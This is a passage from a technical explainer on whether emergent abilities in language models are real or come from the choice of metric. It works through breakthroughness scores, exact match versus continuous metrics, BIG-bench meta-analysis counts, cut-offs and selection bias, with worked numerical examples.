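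The independence assumption often exaggerates the bend. If a model gets every token right on half the questions and 60% of tokens right on the other half, its average token accuracy is 80%. The formula predicts 33% exact match on 5-token answers, but the model would get 54%. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors aren't independent and that the error rate isn't constant across an answer, so their formula is better for explaining the shape of a curve than for predicting exact values.

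### Rounding to the resolution of the test

A real test can't record an accuracy of 0.004%, so the next table shows the 20-token results rounded to the nearest whole number of correct answers on tests of three lengths.

| Questions | Performance after rounding, % | Median increment, points | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 12, 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 50 | 0, 0, 0, 2, 12, 100 | 2 | 50 |
| 40 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 12.5, 100 | 0 | undefined |

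The median increment depends on whether the fourth model, which has a true accuracy of 1.15%, gets a question right. One correct answer out of 100 gives a breakthroughness of 100, and one out of 50 gives 50. On 40 questions, the model's expected number of correct answers is 0.46, which rounds to zero, and the score is no longer finite.

Rounding also makes the results tidier than they would be on a real test. On 100 questions, the fourth model would get none right about 31% of the time, and breakthroughness would then usually be undefined. If the three smaller models get nothing right, breakthroughness is about 100 when the fourth gets one answer right, 50 when it gets two and 33 when it gets three.

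For a family of six models, a finite breakthroughness can't exceed the number of questions if the metric scores each question 0 or 1. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is at most the total number of questions, and the median change between successive models, if it isn't zero, is at least one question. A task with 50 questions therefore can't have a breakthroughness of 80, however suddenly the models improve.

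### GPT-3 arithmetic under two metrics

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on outputs from OpenAI's InstructGPT and GPT-3 models. The tasks were two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, with two solved examples in each prompt. They scored the same outputs by exact match (which they call accuracy) and by token edit distance.

As models got larger, exact-match performance jumped on targets of four or five digits, while performance under edit distance improved smoothly. Exact match fell roughly geometrically as the target got longer, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to target length, which also fitted the formulas. The effect of length is more informative, because with only four model sizes almost any rising curve can look fairly smooth.

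Exact match also looked smooth in their plot of the results with added test questions, where every model scored above chance. But the plot's vertical axis is logarithmic, so a rise from 0.1% to 1% covers the same distance as a rise from 10% to 100%.

Berti and colleagues object that the new axis obscures the jump. On longer targets, accuracy still went from below 10% for the smaller models to nearly 100% for the largest. In the 20-token example, breakthroughness is 93, but taking the logarithm of each result before computing the score reduces it to 5.2. The logarithm of $p^k$ is $k$ times the logarithm of $p$, so the score is 5.2 for any answer length. Extra questions can show that small models have some skill, but they don't reduce a jump in exact match.

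Berti and colleagues also dispute the use of edit distance to measure arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. If a model answers 2724, the edit distance is only 1, assuming one token per digit, but the answer is off by 7,000. They find the edit-distance curves less regular than Schaeffer and colleagues suggest, including for multiplication with target lengths of 1, 3 and 4.

Edit distance has another weakness as a measure of skill. If the target has four tokens and a model writes six wrong ones, the distance is 6. A larger model that writes four wrong ones has a distance of 4, although its only improvement is stopping at the right length.

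These objections are convincing if the question is whether a model can add. They are weaker against the claim that gradual progress on individual digits can produce a jump in complete answers, because that claim only requires edit distance to measure how close the answers are to complete.

### Producing jumps on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps in image models through their choice of metric, although they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities in such models. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the share of photographs whose error was below a fixed cut-off, some cut-offs produced a sharp jump.

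In another experiment, networks of increasing size classified handwritten digits. Accuracy on single digits rose smoothly, but the curve became much sharper when a network got credit only for classifying every digit in a set correctly. The same power law applies here as for tokens, with independent images in place of the tokens of one answer. A network that is right on 90% of digits classifies all ten digits in a set correctly 35% of the time, and one that is right on 99% does so 90% of the time.

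These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created the published jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues say their results don't rule out emergent abilities in large language models.

### LaMDA and multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice tasks need a different explanation because a model can answer them with a single token. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the jumps on these tasks to the multiple choice grade metric, which changes abruptly from 0 to 1 when the correct option becomes more probable than every other option. They tested LaMDA because its outputs were available through BIG-bench. On BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA's multiple choice grade had jumped, the jumps disappeared when they plotted the same models' Brier scores.

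But an abrupt change on each question may not produce a jump in the average. Suppose six models give the correct option an average lead of −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5 percentage points over its strongest rival. If each model's lead is the same on every question, the grades are 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 and 100%. If each model's lead instead varies evenly across the questions, from 10 points below its average to 10 above, the grades are 25, 35, 45, 55, 65 and 75%, which form a straight line.

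Multiple choice grade therefore makes steady progress look like a jump only if the correct option becomes the most probable one on many questions at about the same model size. This is plausible if the questions are very similar, but the metric alone is a weaker explanation for a jump on a varied test.

The LaMDA comparison was also small, covering only four tasks. Berti and colleagues say it removed the signs of emergence from three of them, and they note that the fourth, on matching Swahili and English proverbs, hadn't looked emergent under multiple choice grade either.

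Du and colleagues raise a more serious objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They argue that a model's Brier score can improve without the model getting any better at choosing the right option. On a four-option test where each option is correct equally often, a model that always puts 100% on option A would improve its score from 1.5 to 0.75 by switching to uniform guessing, without learning anything about the questions.

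Du and colleagues therefore treat only scores below 0.75 as progress on a four-option test. They applied the same idea to the LaMDA plots, which show much lower values. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options, so that guessing would score 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five. By these baselines, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing, so the smooth improvement among the smaller models could reflect less extreme probabilities rather than a gain in skill. Even without the division, 0.25 is the right baseline for two options if the score is the squared error on the correct option, as Schaeffer and colleagues define it for that case.

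### Improvement below the jump

Wei and colleagues had already compared metrics on LaMDA, using six BIG-bench tasks that they considered emergent, three with written answers and three multiple-choice. They plotted cross-entropy beside the usual metrics. For models with up to about 27 billion parameters, scores on the usual metrics were close to random, even though cross-entropy improved with model size on all six tasks.

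This agrees with the mathematical model, in which the cross-entropy of a whole answer, $-k \ln p$, can fall steadily while $p^k$ remains close to zero. But on the three tasks with written answers, Wei and colleagues also saw an "elbow" in the improvement of the loss at the model size where exact match or a similar metric began to rise. If the elbow means that the loss began to fall faster, a single power law can't explain it, because under such a law each doubling of model size reduces the loss by less than the previous one.

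The three tasks with options showed a pattern closer to the one Du and colleagues describe. At first, the average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect options rose together. This can happen, even though the probabilities add up to 1, when larger models make fewer extreme predictions. For instance, a model that always puts 99% on one of two options and is right half the time has an average cross-entropy of 2.31. A model that puts 50% on each also chooses correctly half the time, but its cross-entropy is 0.69.

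The averages for correct and incorrect options separated only at larger model sizes, where performance on the tasks also rose substantially. Much of the earlier improvement in cross-entropy on these three tasks may therefore not have been progress in telling right answers from wrong ones. The curves for logical arguments, one of the three tasks, are especially uncertain because it had only 32 examples.

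Wei and colleagues still called all six tasks emergent. They accepted that exact match can hide gradual progress, but they couldn't use cross-entropy to predict where the jump would occur. The tasks also met their definition of emergence, because a model whose answers are all slightly wrong still can't do arithmetic.

They also tried metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which count words or phrases shared with a reference answer. On three tasks with written answers, the jumps appeared under every metric BIG-bench provided. Berti and colleagues cite this as evidence that some abilities are truly emergent.

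A metric that gives partial credit can still change abruptly. BLEU combines matches of one, two, three and four words, and having no matches at any one of these lengths can make the whole score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a three-word answer that matches its reference perfectly but scores 0 because it contains no four-word phrase. In their simulations, both BLEU and a version of ROUGE fell sharply as the per-token error rate rose from 5% to 10%. So a jump under all these metrics is weaker evidence than it seems.

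### Several metrics on the same questions

The most thorough comparison comes from a later paper with some of the same authors. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, scored five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed each question through the calculation that leads to its final mark:

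1. Take the log-probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could write.
2. Convert this to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the available options.
4. Compute accuracy or the Brier score from the resulting probabilities.

For every question, they calculated how closely the result at each stage correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a rank correlation above 0.75 at the first stage, but only 40% did after the division in the third stage. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, while switching to accuracy weakened the correlations more. The correlations weakened in broadly the same order across benchmarks and model families.

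Performance is hard to predict mostly because of how the model spreads probability over the incorrect options. If a model gives the correct one of four options 40%, it gets the question right when the other 60% is spread evenly and wrong when it all goes to one incorrect option. The Brier score also depends on this spread, though less strongly. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues conclude that using the Brier score isn't enough to make performance predictable again, which qualifies the advice readers might take from the LaMDA experiment.

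Their correlations concern individual questions and don't measure jumps in a task's average. But an invented example shows that two continuous metrics can also give very different breakthroughness scores. In the example, six models answer a question with four options, and each also assigns some probability to text other than those options.

| Model | Correct option, % | Each incorrect option, % | Correct option's share of all options, % | Brier score |
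|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 40 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 12 | 4 | 50 | 0.33 |

The raw probability of the correct option rises in a straight line, with a breakthroughness of 5. Dividing it by the total probability of the four options gives a score that stays at chance for the first four models and then rises, so the median increment is zero and breakthroughness is undefined. The first four models have learned to answer with one of the options, but not which option is right.

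Xia and colleagues found that perplexity on the correct option improved smoothly on almost all BIG-bench tasks. Perplexity is a version of cross-entropy that is lower for more probable text. Du and colleagues object that a model's perplexity can fall on correct and incorrect options together, so the smooth curve doesn't show that the model was getting better at choosing the correct one.

### Sudden improvement under continuous metrics

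Some results remain abrupt even under continuous metrics. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested checkpoints from each run on MMLU and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. They scored the same checkpoints by accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. All three metrics improved beyond guessing only after the model's average error on its training text had fallen below about 2.2. The Brier score also improved earlier, but not past the 0.75 that guessing gives.

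This is evidence that all-or-nothing metrics don't explain every threshold. It doesn't show that performance jumps with model size, because the horizontal axis was training error and most points came from partly trained models. Performance climbed gradually after the threshold, so the curve bent where learning began but had no single large step.

Breakthroughness doesn't reliably distinguish a bend from a jump. If six models score 25, 25, 25, 35, 45 and 55%, the median increment is 10 points and breakthroughness is 3. If they score 25, 25, 25, 25, 35 and 45%, the median increment is zero and breakthroughness is undefined. Both families improve by 10 points per model after the bend, and they differ only in how many models come before it.

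Berti and colleagues describe a more direct test with model size, in which Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies, then measured how well they had learned the biographical facts. How much the models learned changed sharply with both model size and the share of biographies in the mixture. Below a critical share, they memorised almost nothing, even when each fact had appeared thousands of times. The sharp changes were also visible in validation loss, a continuous measure of error on text held back from training.

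The mixture was artificial, so the result doesn't show how often such transitions occur in ordinary benchmarks. The clusters that Zhao and colleagues found across seeds also persisted under a continuous loss. Together with the arithmetic experiments, these results suggest that only some published jumps come largely from the metric, so a researcher has to check each task separately.

### Choosing the pair of metrics

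The first decision is what counts as success on the task. If the answer to a sum has one wrong digit, it is usually useless to someone who needs it, so exact match is a sensible metric even though it can produce a jump. A translation may be good even if its wording differs slightly from the reference, so exact match would be far too strict. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and they knew of no study of whether people's judgements have sharp thresholds.

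A second, continuous metric should then measure progress towards the same kind of success. Choosing both metrics before looking at any curves helps, because a researcher with enough options can probably find a metric that gives the preferred shape.

| Task | Metric for success | Continuous metric | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with a written answer | exact string match | log-probability of the complete correct answer | whether gains come from the digits or only from the format |
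| Question with four options | multiple choice grade | correct option's share of the probability on all options | whether the share is above 25% |
| Translation | a rating of whether the meaning is right | log-probability of a reference translation | whether other good translations lose credit |

Computing breakthroughness under both metrics shows whether the jump depends on the choice of metric. In the 20-token example, breakthroughness is 93 for exact match and 5.2 for the log-probability of the correct answer, with linearities of 2.53 and 4.91. Reporting both results shows that complete answers appeared suddenly while the models' predictions improved at a fairly even rate.

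If breakthroughness is high under both metrics, all-or-nothing marking probably isn't the whole explanation for the jump. But a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a sharper jump. Suppose six models have accuracies of 25, 26, 25, 24, 25 and 85%, while the correct option's average share of the probability is 25.0, 25.1, 25.0, 24.9, 25.0 and 70%. Accuracy jumps more, but its breakthroughness is only 61, compared with 451 for the share, because the share fluctuates less among the small models. A report should therefore show both curves as well as the scores.

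Continuous metrics are also useful for forecasting. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites DataDecide, a 2025 collection of experiments with 25 sets of training text and models of 14 sizes. In those experiments, continuous metrics based on probabilities made results on benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag more than 80% predictable from runs that used 0.01% of the target computation, though this did not test breakthroughness.

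*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a stricter check but doesn't report carrying it out. A researcher would score an emergence benchmark with both the original metric and a continuous one, fit a curve to the continuous results from before the jump, and use it to predict the model size at which the jump should occur. This is a better test than comparing the smoothness of two plots because the prediction could be wrong.

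Suppose only the four smaller models in the 20-token example exist. If exact match rose again by as much as it did between the third and fourth models, the fifth would score 2.2%, far below the true 12.2%. Extending the straight line in token accuracy instead predicts that the fifth model gets 90% of tokens right, which implies an exact match of 0.9^20, or 12.2%. The same method predicts 100% for the sixth model. If that model got only 98% of tokens right, its exact match would be 67%, so a two-point error in the token accuracy forecast would become a 33-point error in exact match, the metric that defines success.

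## Counting and selecting tasks by their scores

A program can compute breakthroughness for each combination of task, metric and model family, so researchers can score thousands of curves, then count the high scores or pick tasks for closer study. Schaeffer and colleagues counted high scores across BIG-bench to find which metrics produce jumps. Xia and colleagues picked 18 tasks and followed them through training. Both uses require decisions that the formula doesn't settle, such as how high a score must be to qualify.

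### The BIG-bench meta-analysis

In early 2023, outsiders could query OpenAI's GPT models but not the other families with reported emergent abilities. For those families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to work from published results. They reasoned that if a model family really acquires an ability suddenly, the jump should show up under every reasonable metric. If the metric creates the jump, jumps should appear under only a few metrics, mostly all-or-nothing ones. Their test went as follows:

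1. Treat each combination of a task, a metric and a model family as one scaling curve.
2. Compute breakthroughness for each curve.
3. Count the metrics under which at least one curve shows a possible emergent ability.
4. Repeat the count with a list of emergent abilities that a person compiled by hand.

In the third step, at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 "preferred" metrics showed possible emergence. The paper names three of them: exact string match, multiple choice grade and ROUGE-L-Sum. It describes "many" of the five as nonlinear or discontinuous.

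The fourth step was a check using Jason Wei's list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models* (2022), because a high score only suggests emergence. The BIG-bench abilities on the list appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and two of those metrics, multiple choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of these abilities.

Neither result measures how often jumps occur in BIG-bench. The first, 5 of 39, counts metrics rather than tasks, so it would be the same whether exact string match had produced one jump or a hundred. The 92% is a share of the abilities that Wei had already labelled emergent.

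The paper's text doesn't give the number of abilities behind the 92%. The 137 in the title is an upper limit, because the analysis covered only BIG-bench. If all 137 came from BIG-bench, the remaining 8% would be about 11 abilities, and if half did, it would be five or six. Berti and colleagues place the list in the appendix of the survey by Wei and colleagues, who also count a prompting or training technique as emergent if it helps only large models. Techniques take up 13 of the 23 rows in that survey's summary table. One is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. To compute breakthroughness for a technique, a researcher would first have to plot the difference between performance with and without it.

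### How many tasks use each metric

If most tasks use the same two metrics, it is unsurprising that a high share of emergent abilities appear under them. If half of all the curves use the two metrics, that half accounts for 92% of the emergent abilities and the other half for 8%, so an emergent label is 11.5 times as common under the two metrics as under the others. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

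| Share of curves under the two metrics | How many times as common emergent labels are under them |
|---|---|
| 36% | 20 |
| 50% | 11.5 |
| 70% | 4.9 |
| 80% | 2.9 |
| 92% | 1 |

If the true share is 92%, we learn nothing about the metrics from the finding. Schaeffer and colleagues don't report the share in their text, but Xia and colleagues list 74 multiple-choice tasks with fewer than 1,000 examples each. That is 36% of BIG-bench's 204 tasks, before adding larger multiple-choice tasks or any task with exact string match. If all 74 count under multiple choice grade, the true ratio is at most about 20 and could be much lower.

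The count of 5 in 39 has a similar problem. A metric is counted if even one of its curves jumps, so a metric with many tasks has many more chances to be counted. Suppose that four metrics cover 50 tasks each, the other 35 cover one task each, three model families take every task, and every curve has the same 2% chance of showing a jump. Each of the four common metrics has a 95% chance of showing at least one jump, and each rare metric has a 6% chance. On average, about 6 of the 39 metrics would show a jump, and 85% of all jumps would fall under the four common ones. These invented numbers come close to the published pattern even though the metric has no effect on whether a curve jumps.

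Judging by their names, many of the 39 metrics are probably rare. Eight refer to bias, stereotypes or fairness, and others, such as main_words_match and targets_reached, look specific to one kind of task. Some may also be duplicates, since the list includes accuracy, avg_acc and mean_accuracy as separate metrics. Merging duplicates would change the 39 and possibly the 5.

Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that BIG-bench often scores the same task under several metrics, so the lack of jumps under the other metrics suggests that jumps disappear when the metric changes. That would be good evidence if the comparison were between the same tasks under different metrics. But "preferred" presumably refers to each task's main metric, and if each task was counted only under that metric, the comparison is between different tasks.

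A paired count would settle this. A researcher would take only the combinations of task and model family with results under both an all-or-nothing metric and a continuous one, and count how many jump under just one of the two. Suppose that 15 combinations jump only under the all-or-nothing metric and 2 only under the continuous one. If the two metrics were equally prone to jumps, a split at least this uneven in favor of the all-or-nothing metric would happen about once in 850 tries. The LaMDA comparison of multiple choice grade with Brier scores was paired in this way but covered only four tasks.

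Wei and colleagues gave each BIG-bench task a single label, based on plots of its performance. If Wei's hand-made list came from that work, a task could probably appear on it only under the metric that was plotted. The lack of emergent abilities under log-likelihood, for example, might then mean that nobody had looked at those curves.

The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from the same multiple-choice tasks. Wei and colleagues argue that a lack of partial credit is "at best an incomplete explanation" for emergence, because it also appears on many classification tasks, where answers have no parts to credit. Schaeffer and colleagues count those tasks as support for their view, because multiple choice grade changes abruptly from 0 to 1. The 92% figure combines this mechanism with a very different one, the requirement in exact string match that several tokens all be right. Separate percentages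 for the two metrics would be more informative, since the case for exact string match is stronger.

### Where to put the cut-off

Counting emergent curves requires a cut-off. Berti and colleagues report that Schaeffer and colleagues used 100 and call this "notably stringent". But Schaeffer and colleagues do not state a cut-off in their account of the meta-analysis, in either the conference paper or the May 2023 preprint, so it is unclear where the figure comes from.

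A cut-off of 100 is strict. On a metric that runs from 0 to 100%, the range is at most 100 points, so a score above 100 requires a median increment of less than one point. Berti and colleagues suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might reasonably count as emergent too, but their own example of a jump, the curve of 5, 10, 20 and 90%, scores only 8.5.

Lowering the cut-off to 8 would include Berti and colleagues' example, but also a straight line through ten models, which scores 9. No single cut-off works for all families. The next table applies both cut-offs to four curves.

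| Performance, smallest model first | $B$ | Above 20 | Above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 20, 90 | 8.5 | no | no |
| 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 90 | 89 | yes | no |
| 1, 2, 3, 81, 5, 6 | 80 | yes | no |
| 25.00, 25.01, 25.02, 25.03, 25.04, 26.54 | 154 | yes | yes |

The only curve above 100 belongs to a family that improves by about one and a half points. The cut-off of 20 includes the curve that jumps late to 90%, but it also includes a family whose largest model scores 6%. Requiring a minimum difference in performance between the largest and smallest models, such as 20 points, would exclude both unwanted curves.

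A test's length affects whether it reaches a cut-off, because noise on the plateau affects the median increment. The next table gives the approximate number of questions a test needs for a jump from 25% to 75% to typically reach each cut-off. It assumes that the models' errors are independent, that the plateau is flat, and that only the largest model is above it.

| Models in the family | Questions needed for $B$ = 20 | Questions needed for $B$ = 100 |
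|---|---|---|
| 4 | 570 | 15,000 |
| 6 | 410 | 11,000 |
| 10 | 310 | 8,700 |

With a cut-off of 100, a six-model family on a 1,000-question test would usually not count as emergent. On a 10,000-question test, a ten-model family would meet the cut-off, but a six-model family would score just below it.

Some curves can't pass a cut-off of 100. These include the curves of three-model families and any six-model curve with a finite score on a test of 100 or fewer questions, each scored 0 or 1. Curves with a zero median all pass if the program treats their scores as infinite, but are left out of the count if it drops them.

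A fairer method would set a separate cut-off for each combination of family size and test length, such as the score that only 1% of simulated flat and straight curves exceed. Reporting the count at several cut-offs, such as 20, 50 and 100, would also show how much the conclusion depends on the cut-off.

### False alarms in a large search

Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that people who inspect enough curves will find some that jump by chance. They estimate that there are about a million curves, many more than the 88,000 that their own factors multiply to.

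A flat curve gets a very high score only if most of its increments happen to be tiny. With four models, two of the three increments must be tiny, and the chance of this falls with the square of the cut-off. With six models, three of the five must be tiny, and the chance falls with the cube. For independent, normally distributed noise, the chance that a flat curve's breakthroughness is above a high positive cut-off $b$ is roughly

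$$\frac{0.65}{b^2} \ \text{(four models)} \qquad\qquad \frac{5.3}{b^3} \ \text{(six models)}$$

The table multiplies these chances by the number of curves.

| Models | Cut-off | False alarms in 88,000 flat curves | False alarms in a million flat curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 140 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 100 | 6 | 65 |
| 6 | 20 | 58 | 660 |
| 6 | 100 | 0.5 | 5 |

With six models and a cut-off of 100, a search of a million independent flat curves would almost certainly produce a false alarm, but a search of 88,000 would produce none about 63% of the time. The warning about chance findings is therefore much weaker for six-model families at that cut-off than it would be for a search of a million curves. It is still strong for four-model families, and for any family at a cut-off of 20.

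These are rough upper figures for BIG-bench, because many tasks have real trends and most metrics suit only a few tasks. The curves also overlap, so if the largest model in a family does well by chance on one set of questions, its results may jump under several metrics at once. False alarms then come in groups, though their average number stays the same, and five high scores on one task may all come from a single accident.

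False alarms caused by noise alone also have a small range of scores. On a 100-question test with true accuracy at 25%, the highest and lowest of six results typically differ by about 11 points. Requiring a gain of 20 points would remove most of these cases, whatever the cut-off for breakthroughness.

The same arithmetic affects the count of metrics. If noise produces a few high scores at random, most of them will belong to the metrics with the most curves, so common metrics will again look more prone to jumps.

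### The claim that 8% remain emergent

Zhao and colleagues later turned the 92% figure into a different claim, which the original figure doesn't support. Citing Schaeffer and colleagues, they write that some breakthrough capabilities "remain emergent" and put them at 8% of BIG-bench's high-breakthroughness datasets.

The 92% figure came from Wei's hand-made list, so it isn't the percentage of tasks with high breakthroughness. The remaining 8% are abilities that appeared under two other metrics, not abilities that survived a change of metric. Those two metrics could still create jumps, as BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum can.

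The 92% figure has the opposite gap, because nobody re-scored all those abilities under continuous metrics and some might still jump. From the published counts alone, anywhere from none to all of them could remain emergent under a suitable continuous metric.

### Counts by other methods

Prompting can change the number of tasks counted as emergent as much as the cut-off does. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks. Without solved examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks, one on Hindu knowledge and one on the grammar of nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that most apparent emergent abilities depend on learning from examples in the prompt. Any count of emergent tasks should therefore be reported with the number of examples the models saw.

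Sun and Wang (2025) used a much larger sample of models, with 1,186 tested on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. They fitted smooth curves that allowed for differences in architecture and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve benchmarks. Performance changed continuously with size, although it sometimes fell or levelled off.

This is good evidence that broad benchmarks don't jump at one size across the whole population of models, but weaker evidence about single model families. If one family jumps at 7 billion parameters and another at 30 billion, the average over both can rise gradually. Each benchmark also covers many skills, unlike a narrow BIG-bench task such as modified arithmetic.

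Any count also depends on the models available at the time. Wei and colleagues found dozens of BIG-bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. They also cite Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, given one solved example, failed to beat chance at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the architecture might be to blame. PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without the architectural changes they had proposed. A 2022 count would have moved this task from "flat" to "emergent" once it included PaLM's results.

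### Selecting tasks for closer study

Xia and colleagues used the scores to choose tasks instead of counting them. They began with the 74 multiple-choice tasks, gave the OPT models two solved examples per question, and computed both scores from the final versions of six models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They then inspected the curves by eye, because they didn't trust the scores to identify the patterns alone. This produced two groups:

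| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Linearity (12) | date_understanding, fantasy_reasoning, figure_of_speech_detection, hhh_alignment, implicit_relations, intent_recognition, misconceptions, nonsense_words_grammar, similarities_abstraction, simple_ethical_questions, strange_stories, undo_permutation |
| Breakthroughness (6) | code_line_description, human_organs_senses, implicatures, phrase_relatedness, swahili_english_proverbs, what_is_the_tao |

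The paper gives no numerical cut-off for either score, so another researcher couldn't reproduce the groups from the formulas alone. The six breakthroughness tasks make up 8% of the 74, but this isn't an estimate of how common jumps are, since the paper doesn't say whether the group includes every task that fitted the pattern. The remaining 56 tasks belong to neither group, so conclusions about the two groups may not apply to most of the benchmark.

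Two tasks show that the labels carry over poorly between studies. Swahili and English proverbs is a breakthroughness task here, but it didn't look emergent for LaMDA under multiple choice grade. The grammar of nonsense words is a linearity task here, but it was one of the two exceptions that Lu and colleagues found using prompts without solved examples. As with figure-of-speech detection, the model families differed.

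### What happened during training

Xia and colleagues selected the tasks to see how models learn the two kinds. They tested 147 checkpoints from the six OPT models, between 18 and 36 per model, and plotted accuracy against validation perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text that it didn't train on. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

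Average accuracy rose steeply on the breakthroughness tasks once validation perplexity fell below 8, but gradually on the linearity tasks. The researchers also tracked the perplexity of the answer options. On the linearity tasks, the correct and incorrect options became more probable together for most of training and separated only towards the end. On the breakthroughness tasks, the gap between them began to widen at a validation perplexity of about 8 in the two largest models. Accuracy therefore improved because the correct option became more probable relative to the incorrect ones, even though those could also become more probable.

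The threshold is close to the one Du and colleagues reported for their exam questions, a loss of 2.2, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 9. But the two studies used different training text and different tokenizers, which both affect perplexity, so the agreement may be accidental.

Across all 74 tasks, a small and a large model with the same validation perplexity had about the same average accuracy. On this evidence, size matters mainly because larger models reach lower perplexities. This also suggests that a scaling curve may jump because the final models are far apart in perplexity and the threshold lies between two of them.

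When the researchers plotted each breakthroughness task separately, accuracy fluctuated a lot between checkpoints, but they describe the overall growth during training as smooth and continuous. This fits with the steep rise below a perplexity of 8, because a rise can be steep and still pass through many intermediate values. An invented example shows the effect on the score:

| Curve | Performance | $B$ | Straight-line value |
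|---|---|---|---|
| Six final models, by size | 25, 26, 25, 27, 28, 60 | 35 | 5 |
| Ten checkpoints of the largest model | 25, 25, 26, 28, 32, 37, 43, 49, 55, 60 | 7 | 9 |

Both curves end with the same model at 60%. The checkpoints fill in the gap between 28% and 60%, where the curve by size has no points.

Schaeffer and colleagues list too few measurements among large models as one cause of apparent jumps, and the OPT results are better evidence for this than for their separate finding that jumps become gradual under other metrics. Xia and colleagues say their result reinforces the finding about metrics, but they used multiple-choice accuracy, an all-or-nothing metric, throughout. Their curves are smoother because they had more measurements.

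Smooth learning during training also doesn't rule out a sudden jump in performance as models get larger. A large model could learn a task gradually while a smaller one never learns it, however long it trains. Testing for such a jump directly would require training models between 30 and 175 billion parameters, the two largest sizes in the study.

### Selection and luck

Choosing tasks because their curves jump makes the jumps look larger than they are. Suppose that each of the 74 tasks has 100 questions and that true accuracy is flat at 25%. The last increment then has a standard error of about 6 points, so the largest of the 74 last increments will be about 15 points on average. A researcher who selects that task and plots the same results will see an improvement that isn't real. The manual check by Xia and colleagues would probably exclude a jump this small, but luck can also add several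 points to a real jump.

A simple safeguard is to split each test in half at random, select tasks using the results on one half, and plot the results on the other. Most jumps caused by lucky questions will then disappear from the plots, leaving the real ones. Scores will be noisier because each half has fewer questions, and on a 100-question task they may be too noisy.

Splitting the questions doesn't protect against a final checkpoint that happens to be unusually good. For OPT, comparing neighbouring checkpoints can help. The last two checkpoints of the 175-billion-parameter model in the study are only 4,000 training steps apart, out of about 140,000, so they should have nearly the same skills. If a task's score jumps with one checkpoint but not the other, the task doesn't belong in the breakthroughness group.
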